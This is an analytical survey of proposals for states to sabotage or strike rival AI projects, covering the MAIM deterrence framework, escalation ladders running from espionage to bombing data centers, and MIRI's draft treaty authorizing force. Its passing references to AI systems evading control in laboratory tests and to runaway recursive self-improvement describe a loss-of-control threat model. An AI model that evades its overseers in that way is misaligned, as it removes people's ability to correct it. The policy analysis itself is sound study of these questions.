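# Preventive Sabotage and Coercive Nonproliferation Against Rival AI Projects

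## Terms and background: stopping a rival state's AI project by sabotage or force

A state that fears what a rival is building can try to stop the work before it succeeds, as states have done with nuclear programs. A small literature dating from 2025 covers whether states will do the same to AI projects, and whether they should. Much of it is American and concerned with the United States and China. The projects it considers aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks.

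In the hardest case, an intelligence service reports that a rival's leading laboratory will soon go from using AI to assist its researchers to letting AI systems do the research alone, with each generation designing the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this an intelligence recursion in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. That would nominally equal the labor of a million researchers, but their argument relies on a much smaller gain, since a tenfold speedup would already fit a decade of AI development into a year.

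The government that receives this report can wait, but if the report is right, it will lose its chance to act. It can negotiate, but the laboratory can keep working during the talks. It can quietly sabotage the project and hope to delay it by some unknown number of months. Or it can bomb the data centers, which means openly attacking what may well be a nuclear-armed state. It will also have to choose with poor information, since outsiders will probably struggle to track a rival's progress precisely.

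Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), he urges policymakers to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, an option that few people outside the field knew anyone was considering. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, highlighted the passages on cyberattack and on bombing data centers "with conventional munitions". That headline is more aggressive than the recommendation, which is part of a list that also includes diplomatic channels with China. Stokes also doubts that AGI is as central a goal for China's AI community as it is for Silicon Valley's.

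### Why an AI project might be stoppable at all

Software is usually hard to destroy because it is easy to copy. Frontier AI is an exception as long as making it requires an industrial plant. The largest site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, is the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. A site that large is hard to hide. Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and sometimes infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better.

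The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. In 2025, four designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that AI chips need. Skilled people are scarce too. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*) puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. He also lists electricity and lithography machines as limits on the AI race, though he uses the list to argue for arms control, not sabotage.

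Data centers have already been attacked in an ordinary war. In early October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones (Connor Martin, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The attacks show that data centers can be hit, but they are much weaker evidence that hitting them would stop a frontier AI project, because a large project may be able to move its work elsewhere.

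The world's AI compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems, is spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered 86 sites in September 2026, which together held an estimated 44% of the total, so more than half was at sites not on the list. Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025. But an owner with many sites can move work between them, which helps the defender. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Closing chip plants would also take time to have an effect, because it delays the next data center but leaves the chips already installed running.

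A state can lose the ability to stop a rival's AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes this point in a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster. Rivals can probably see and damage one another's projects while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. If training comes to need fewer chips, the projects become harder to see.

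### Two fears

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would run such risks because a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether the rival keeps control of it or loses control. A state may fear one of these outcomes without fearing the other.

The fear of dominance assumes that the AI works and obeys its owner. A state that alone had such an AI might develop weapons or defenses that no other state could match, perhaps even a way to locate the submarines and mobile launchers needed for nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme outcome a strategic monopoly, in which one state controls the fate of the others. There are good reasons to doubt that AI would lead to this. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would neither make a disarming first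 strike reliable nor provide a perfect defense, so a nuclear-armed state would remain nearly impossible to conquer. Stokes holds that AGI would not by itself bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a tolerable cost.

These doubts may not do much to reduce the risk of attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the same collection, points out that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly expects to lose everything has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to others, in which case the attacker could be the state that is ahead.

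The fear of losing control is that the AI will not obey. A recursion could advance faster than people can supervise it, and the harm would spread beyond the state that started it. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, and that it probably ends in human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues also call loss of control highly likely if anyone begins a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. Someone who accepts those estimates has a reason to stop the project even if a close ally is running it.

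The two fears therefore lead to different targets. A state that fears a rival's dominance would want to stop its strongest competitor, however careful that competitor is, and may also look beyond the laboratory to military programs that would use the AI. That fear gives it no reason to stop its own work. A state that fears loss of control would want to stop whoever is about to start a dangerous recursion, which could be an ally, a private company or its own national project. That fear gives it no reason to interfere with a data center that merely serves consumers.

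The two fears also imply different definitions of success. A state that fears domination might be content to steal the rival's system and catch up, and Stokes recommends preparing to do that if China reaches AGI first. For a state that fears loss of control over AI, theft makes matters worse because two governments then have the dangerous system. Covert tampering with a training run poses a similar problem, since it may slow a competitor but could also leave the competitor with a system it understands less well than it thinks. Governments will probably cite both fears, and they should explain which one determined their choice of target.

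### Preventive action and its neighbors

Preventive action is force or sabotage against a threat that may grow but is not imminent, whereas preemptive action is force against an imminent attack. Preventive action was considered during the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

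Writers on AI do not always distinguish "preventive" from "preemptive," and Hendrycks and colleagues use both for attacks on data centers. In the opening case, the recursion is weeks away, which makes the decision urgent. But the imminent event is a new capability, not an attack, so sabotaging the laboratory would be preventive however short the deadline. One could argue that an uncontrollable AI is itself the attack, since no one would need to make any further decision, but that would stretch preemption well past its usual meaning and rely on a forecast that experts dispute.

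Mueller uses what he describes as a loose definition of preventive attack. The targets include laboratories, chip foundries, power supplies, AI models and the people who build or finance them. The means range from missiles and cyberattacks to assassination and psychological warfare.

Sabotage, the deliberate damage of a project by cyber or physical means, covers much of that range and can be open or secret. It often appears alongside two other policies, export controls and espionage. Export controls withhold a state's own goods, such as chips or the machines that make them, and damage nothing the rival already has. Espionage takes information and leaves the project running, but in practice it can be hard to tell apart from sabotage. An intruder who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to alter them, and a victim who finds the intruder cannot be sure which was intended. Hendrycks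 and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder (an ordered list of increasingly severe actions) that puts the theft of a trained model on the same rung as covert damage to training, above ordinary spying.

All of these acts can serve deterrence, which means persuading someone not to act. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed, and deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gain. Both sides can use either kind, which causes some confusion. A state that wants to stop a rival from starting a recursion can threaten to disable the project, so that the money spent on it is wasted (denial), or threaten something else the rival values (punishment). The builder can discourage saboteurs by hardening and duplicating its facilities or by promising to retaliate. Mueller, who writes mainly about the builder's problem, adds that denial fails against attacks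 that cost almost nothing, because even a tiny chance of success makes them worth trying. Some attacks on AI are that cheap. Retaliation in kind also does little to deter a state already losing the race, which might gladly lose its own AI program to be rid of the leader's.

Coercive nonproliferation is the broader policy of using threats, sabotage or force, rather than consent, to keep others from acquiring a capability. A nonproliferation treaty that countries join freely is not coercive, but it becomes coercive toward a country that never joined if the members threaten to bomb that country's data centers.

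### Three senses of legitimacy

People use the word "legitimacy" in at least three senses. An act has legal legitimacy if the law permits it. It has moral legitimacy if good reasons justify it, including to those it harms. It has perceived legitimacy if other governments and publics accept it as right, whether or not it is legal or morally justified.

Suppose the government in the opening case secretly disables the laboratory's power supply without hurting anyone. The government's spies had good evidence that the laboratory's own tests showed the AI evading control and that the managers meant to go ahead anyway. No international body approved the operation, and it may well be unlawful. Many people would find it morally defensible if they knew the facts. But the evidence is secret, so when the operation comes to light, most of the world sees a great power protecting its lead. Publishing the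 evidence a year later might change that perception, but it wouldn't change whether the operation was lawful or what the government had reason to do at the time.

The UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against each other, except in self-defense against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorizes it. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Nearly everything described above is preventive, so its legality is doubtful, though how the Charter applies to sabotage of an AI project is a separate question.

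### Five views

Writers who take the opening case seriously differ over who, if anyone, may use force and on whose authority.

- Deterrence by mutual sabotage: each power's ability to disable the others' projects should keep all of them from a bid for dominance, an arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.
- Enforcement by a treaty coalition: states that agree to limit dangerous AI should also be ready to stop those who break the limits or refuse them.
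- Prevention by a single power: one state, in most versions the United States, should stop its rivals on its own judgment.
- Force only with multilateral authorization: no state or self-appointed group may attack an AI project without prior approval from a body that represents many states, above all the Security Council.
- Restraint and resilience: states should prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI instead of threatening to prevent it, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to do.

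## Deterrence by mutual sabotage: the MAIM proposal

In 2024, some American strategists proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would widen its lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to other countries. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued against this plan in the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), saying that China was already too close behind, that satellites would spot its data center, and that rivals would see the project as extremely escalatory. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, partly to offer a better plan.

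Their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the deterrence part of a larger strategy that also covers nonproliferation (keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists) and competitiveness (for example, making more chips at home). Hendrycks expects the United States and China to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones while each prevents the other from building superintelligence, so the plan wouldn't stop AI altogether.

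### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival controls it, so other states don't need to work out which will happen before they act. Promises wouldn't reassure those states much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. They worry most about speed, because a state with superhuman AI scientists could develop and field one new weapon after another before anyone else could respond.

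The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the builder keeps control and gains a lot, but not enough to threaten anyone's survival. Hendrycks told Frazier that anyone who expects this must be betting that technology is nearly exhausted and that more intelligence would bring no destabilizing breakthroughs. That seems too strong, since Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects real gains from superintelligence but thinks they will come slowly and unevenly, with no single moment when one state could achieve total dominance. Other critics note that the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The premise is therefore much more convincing to people who expect a fast recursion than to those who expect steady progress.

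The next premise is that rivals can disable a superintelligence project. Besides the exposed data centers, Hendrycks and Khoja cite security at most laboratories, which they call "remarkably lax". They also believe a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Hendrycks and his coauthors doubt that the builder could protect its project in time. The data centers are hard to put underground because they are so large and produce so much heat. Hendrycks adds that securing a laboratory against a superpower's spies would take many years and could drive away much of its workforce, since the laboratory would have to dismiss foreign staff or demand security clearances. All of this would slow the AI work.

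This premise may not stay true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, MAIM would rely on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will hold back, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck its project before completion has little reason to start. The standoff needs no treaty, since it exists as soon as the powers recognize that they can sabotage one another's projects. Hendrycks and Schmidt made the same case to a wider public in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (March 2025), where they predict that MAIM will become "the default regime".

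Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has put rough numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States is the builder and China the saboteur, and breaks the argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
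- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM comes about. They are one analyst's guesses, but the breakdown is useful because the last claim is easy to miss in the original argument. Even if rivals are willing and able to sabotage a project, its owner might still continue. Delaney notes that the estimates also affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

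Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to press on. That state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose a slower path if its rivals reserved their most serious threats for a recursion.

### The escalation ladder

MAIM doesn't start with bombs. On the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a state generally moves up when the milder action has failed.

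1. **Espionage.** An intelligence service finds out what the rival is building and how far along it is. The threshold is very low. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that spies don't need much of an excuse to look into a rival's AI.
2. **Covert sabotage.** The saboteur secretly degrades the project, so that training produces a worse system than it should, and the owner may put this down to bad luck. A state would do this once its spies report a project that could bring dominance or loss of control.
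3. **Overt cyberattack.** The saboteur visibly disrupts a data center or its power supply. A state would turn to this when secret interference is too weak or too slow.
4. **Physical attack.** The saboteur destroys data centers or the infrastructure around them. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a last resort if cyberattacks fail, and Hendrycks told Frazier that it would be "pretty needless".
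5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute joins the existing ladders that lead to conventional or nuclear war. They reserve this for dire circumstances.

The main trigger for severe sabotage is a recursion, but the builder's behavior matters too. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a rival that hardens its project, rejects demands for transparency and continues despite milder sabotage. They say other states would then have ample proof of hostile intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They don't specify those steps, but physical attack and war are the main ones left.

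Each step on the ladder also serves as a warning that the saboteur is prepared to take the next one, which gives both sides time to negotiate. Covert sabotage works poorly as a warning, because the victim may blame a failed training run on a software bug. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage deters in any case. That may be true of the general risk, but the builder can't learn from an anonymous attack whose limit it has crossed or what would satisfy them.

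The steps aren't evenly spaced either. Delaney considers cyberattacks already normal between rivals, whereas missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted practice. His ladder includes assassinating researchers and goes as far as nuclear detonations, and he thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. A state that finds overt cyberattacks insufficient would face a much bigger decision than any it had made so far.

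### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states will be tempted to sabotage superintelligence projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They present MAIM as a way to make this less dangerous, and most of their practical advice is about stopping a limited attack from turning into a war.

One measure is to clarify the escalation ladder in advance. If the great powers have discussed it, the victim of a cyberattack on a data center is less likely to mistake a limited act against an AI project for the start of an invasion. The ladder doesn't need an exact threshold for every response. Hendrycks and Khoja see some ambiguity as useful, and note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons but have never specified how destructive.

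Another measure is to build data centers in remote places. Hendrycks takes this from the nuclear idea of city avoidance, in which each side targets the other's military bases and spares its cities. A data center that shares a power plant with a city is a bad target, because an attack on the plant would also cut power to the city's residents. But a country that follows this measure would be choosing its building sites partly to make them easier for a rival to attack.

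The strangest advice is against hardening AI projects, since governments normally want to protect valuable projects from foreign spies and saboteurs. Under MAIM, strong protection can look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and it leaves rivals with only the more violent options. When Frazier expressed hope that someone had told the government about a weakness in the laboratories' workplace software, Hendrycks replied that he wasn't asking companies to secure themselves against states.

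This is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the same strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says developers must guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) like classified intelligence. The two could be compatible if a laboratory were secure enough to keep out terrorists but not a superpower. But that level of security would be hard to hit, and if a superpower stole a model, it could leak again from there.

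Transparency would reduce the need for spying. Hendrycks compares it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed one another to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. If rivals can see that a data center serves only consumers, they have no reason to attack it. But such agreements can break down, and the United States and Russia have both left the treaty.

Inspections by AI are a more speculative way to get the same information. An AI system would examine the code and activity inside a data center and report only whether the owner was following the rules, so that the inspecting country learned no trade secrets. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector at a time when they feared that advanced AI might be untrustworthy. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention location verification, which would let states confirm where advanced chips are.

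The most ambitious measure is a joint off-switch, which would let the parties shut down a dangerous project without attacking it. Rivals would not have to exploit a vulnerability, because the builder would have accepted one. The switch would work only for data centers that the other side knew about, so it would depend on the inspections.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAD, each side refrains from attacking because it knows the other would retaliate. If either side fires its weapons, deterrence has failed.

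Under MAIM, the saboteur tries to make a rival's project fail before it produces superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, whereas MAD relies on deterrence by punishment, so MAIM doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for generations, but Hendrycks and Khoja only hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

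Critics think this difference removes what made MAD stable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, because MAD relied on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM relies on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ but think MAIM should not be judged by the standards of retaliatory deterrence. They add that MAD worked even though conditions often fell short of its assumptions.

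A poor analogy doesn't refute the proposal, as they say, but if MAIM works differently from MAD, then MAD's long record isn't evidence that MAIM will succeed. Hendrycks's other comparison has the same problem, since it also relies on retaliation. He told Frazier that China doesn't take down the American power grid because the United States would probably do the same in return. Iran is a closer precedent, but in that case a superpower was acting against a much weaker state.

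### Description or advocacy

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing how states will behave and do not advocate attacks. On the podcast, Hendrycks similarly described "where the world might be at later" and did not claim that China was already thinking this way. The distinction is reasonable, because someone can predict that states will threaten one another's AI projects and also look for ways to make the result less violent.

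Hendrycks and Schmidt also go beyond prediction and advise the United States on what to do. They say in TIME that the country must make clear that a rival's destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation". The word is confusing, because Hendrycks later distinguished what they propose from retaliation. They recommend that the United States increase surveillance of foreign AI programs and expand its cyberattack capabilities. On the podcast, Hendrycks advised developing cyberattacks against data centers and the power plants around them. The executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* that the paper is "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action".

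Hendrycks supports building up cyber capabilities because, he argues, a state with good cyber options has less need for missiles. That's plausible, but cyberattacks are also cheaper and less conspicuous than missile strikes, which could make sabotage more common.

The statement is accurate in a narrow sense, because none of MAIM's proponents cited here calls for an attack today. They do advocate threatening attacks and preparing for them. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were autonomously designing the next generation. Some such commitment would be hard to avoid, because a threat deters only if others believe that someone would carry it out.

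Delaney distinguishes the original paper's claim that MAIM is likely to arise from its claim that people should try to make it more likely and more stable. The second claim depends on the alternatives. He compares a MAIM crisis that becomes a nuclear war, a long slowdown that the United States and China negotiate, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks a safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of military strikes to get that pause, while someone more worried about nuclear winter would put avoiding escalation first.

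### Self-defense or coercion

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the paper, calls the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one being unilateral and coercive, while its rivals are only trying to preserve some balance of power. In their view, the threat of sabotage can be proportionate and justifiable against a bid for complete power, especially one that might defeat nuclear deterrence, and others could consider such a bid an act of war.

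The two sides are partly addressing different questions. "Unilateral" describes who decides and "coercive" describes the means, while self-defense is a reason for acting, so a state can defend itself by unilateral and coercive means. Hendrycks and Khoja could therefore accept RAND's description and still think sabotage is justified, but they would need to explain why the threatened state may judge its own case. They propose multilateral talks about red lines, but each state would still decide for itself when to act. Every great power would be vulnerable to the same treatment, which might make the arrangement fairer but doesn't explain why each state may judge its own case.

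Their moral claim also depends on the project being a bid for total power. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, but a company might want one simply to make better products, and its government may not have decided anything. They could reply that the danger is the same whatever the motive. If a recursion is as dangerous as they believe, that's a serious reason to stop it, but a saboteur acting for that reason can't claim to be resisting an aggressor. The self-defense argument is more persuasive when the fear is loss of control, because the builder is then imposing a risk on everyone, including its allies, whatever it intends.

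Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people don't yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials understand the stakes better, and they point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many in 1930. They say that once norms have adapted, states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad.

This is a prediction about perceived legitimacy, so it has no bearing on whether sabotage is lawful today. It can't support the moral claim either, because people sometimes come to accept things that are wrong. Ideas about strategy can change enormously, as they did with MAD, but they won't necessarily change in favor of sabotage. Governments might instead become less tolerant of attacks on data centers as hospitals and banks come to depend on them. The prediction is more plausible for cyberattacks, which states already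 carry out, than for missile strikes. Delaney thinks strikes would require China to radically rethink its foreign and military policy, and that this might not happen in time.

### From threats to verified agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja don't want states to rely on spying and threats forever. They expect deterrence to lead to agreements, because the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to want inspections. The builder wants to avoid a mistaken attack on a harmless data center, and the rival wants better information than its spies can provide. The rival's ability to do damage also gives it some leverage when it asks for inspections. Once inspections work, the two can agree on more precise limits, including earlier red lines that leave more time to respond. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can still disable its project.

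This is why they would not begin with a voluntary halt. Wary rivals would be unlikely to accept one without a reliable way to detect and stop cheating, and they would not hurry to build such a system without a strong reason. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might allow superintelligence, but only much later and under more agreeable conditions, such as a multilateral project or one that clearly shared the benefits.

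Delaney agrees that verification is crucial, because without it each side would be under pressure to break out before the other did. He recommends investing in verification research whether or not one favors MAIM, since any agreement to pause or limit AI would need verification.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that fear of sabotage leads to openness. A government that fears sabotage might open its data centers to inspectors, but it might also hide, disperse or fortify them, as Mazarr recommends in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Inspections could even make sabotage easier by showing a rival what to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that protection will be slow and expensive, and that other states will treat it as a hostile act. If hiding a frontier project becomes cheap, fear of sabotage could make agreement harder to reach.

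*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an older proposal that starts with an agreement. In 2023, MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. If a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

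## Enforcement by a treaty coalition

Yudkowsky's moratorium would be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down their large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He wanted member countries to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, even if enforcing it meant striking a country with nuclear weapons.

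In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky applies this to North Korea, which he says is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he thinks the other powers should tell it to shut the site down or they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with a nuclear strike, but he doesn't think that risk should stop them from destroying the data center. He rules out any first use of nuclear weapons by the coalition.

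He defends this by arguing that the force would work like law. People know they can pay their taxes and be left alone, and a government should likewise know exactly what would bring an attack and how to avoid one. He wants the threat stated bluntly and early because wars have started when leaders misread polite warnings. One of his examples is Hitler, who on one historical view took Britain's diplomatic language about Poland as conciliatory.

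All of this assumes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, wherever it was built. Researchers at MIRI argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That is a good argument for a halt but a weaker one for bombing a nuclear-armed state, because the bombing could itself cause a catastrophe.

### What Article XII permits

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its drafters offer as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that a new international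 agency could monitor.

*Article XII* sets the rules for using force. It calls such uses "Protective Actions" and presents them as self-defense under the UN Charter, though declaring this in a treaty doesn't settle the legal question. A member may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The target need not be a member.

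Under Article II, members must assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. They therefore don't have to argue about intentions, but the assumption applies at a very low threshold. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, so a company that repeated one of those training runs without permission would count as seeking superintelligence.

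Force is supposed to be a last resort. Members should first try trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Any action must be necessary and proportionate. It can be cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military attacks on AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it. The attacker may not use it to annex territory or overthrow a government. The requirement to limit harm to civilians is weak because it applies only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

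The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. This would help with a problem in MAIM, where the victim of anonymous sabotage can't tell whose limit it has crossed. However, the attacker can delay the statement until "security permits", so it could keep a covert operation secret for a long time. The action must end once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the relevant chips, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

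Other members promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action or impose sanctions over it. Afterward, the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action and reports to a conference of all the members. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the attacker, make it give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. These penalties are designed mainly for states that break the limits on AI, and they are a poor fit for a state that has attacked the wrong site. Article XII doesn't require the attacker to compensate anyone.

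### What the later draft changed

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented this version the following May. The text of Article XII is nearly unchanged, but the body that reviews attacks is very different.

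In the book's draft, the Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. Nobody has a veto, so if everyone voted, eight members could condemn an American strike over American objections. In the later draft, the Council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. It no longer reports to a conference of the members, and nothing requires a state to recuse itself when the Council reviews that state's attack. It seems either power could block a finding against itself, while every other member would answer to both.

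Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because they think it reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can respond faster. They leave room for other powerful states to negotiate a seat. They may well be right that the United States and China would reject anything less favorable. But it's harder to claim that the rules bind everyone equally if each of the two strongest enforcers can veto criticism of its own actions.

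They mention force explicitly in the agreement, though similar agreements often leave it implicit, because they consider the threat central to making the agreement work and want everyone to understand it, and because writing it down lets them add limits. The second reason seems right. States already sabotage one another's weapons programs without a treaty telling them to, and a treaty that avoided the subject would leave them just as free to do so, with no agreed restrictions.

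### The same project inside and outside the treaty

Suppose a medium-sized country starts a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit, in an undeclared data center, and a foreign intelligence service finds out.

If the country is a member, it has broken its promises to respect the limit and declare its chips. Another member can file a complaint, which the country must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unconvincing, the Council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The country also has some protection, since inspectors need its approval and it can file its own complaint if another member misuses Protective Actions. But it has promised not to retaliate against a measured attack on its territory.

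Leaving the treaty wouldn't help a member much. It would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and Article XII would still apply to it afterward.

Now suppose that the country never signed but its project is just as dangerous. It doesn't have to declare the data center, answer questions or admit inspectors. The complaint procedure is only for members, so the country isn't entitled to a warning and can't challenge an attack, though a friendly member could do so on its behalf. It hasn't agreed to refrain from retaliation, and neither have any allies outside the treaty. Article XII nevertheless lets members attack it on the same terms. The article refers to activities "in violation of" the treaty's other articles, but those articles are promises that only members have made.

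The treaty changes what its members owe one another, so each knows that the rest won't punish it for a justified attack on an outsider. But the treaty can't give them a new right against the outsider, because the outsider never granted one. Yudkowsky conceded soon after his 2023 article that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary.

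The case for attacking the outsider therefore has to rest on the danger itself. A country can't acquire a right to endanger everyone on Earth by declining to sign a treaty. That's a strong argument if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but it would be equally strong if there were no treaty. If the outsider sincerely disagrees about the danger, neither draft provides a forum where it can argue its case. Yudkowsky's comparison with taxes is weakest here, because a taxpayer who never signed the tax code can still go to court and vote in a decent state.

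Small members also have less say than their consent to the treaty suggests. The book's draft lets any member block an amendment, but the later draft lets the United States and China amend the agreement by themselves. The head of its technical body can also change the training limits immediately for thirty days if delay would be a security risk. A country could therefore join under one limit and become a lawful target under another, and it could still be a target after leaving.

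MIRI wants as few countries as possible to remain outside the treaty. In a post about countries that refuse to join, it proposes giving members access to supervised computing power and helping poorer members with the costs. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. A coalition that included China, the United States and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out.

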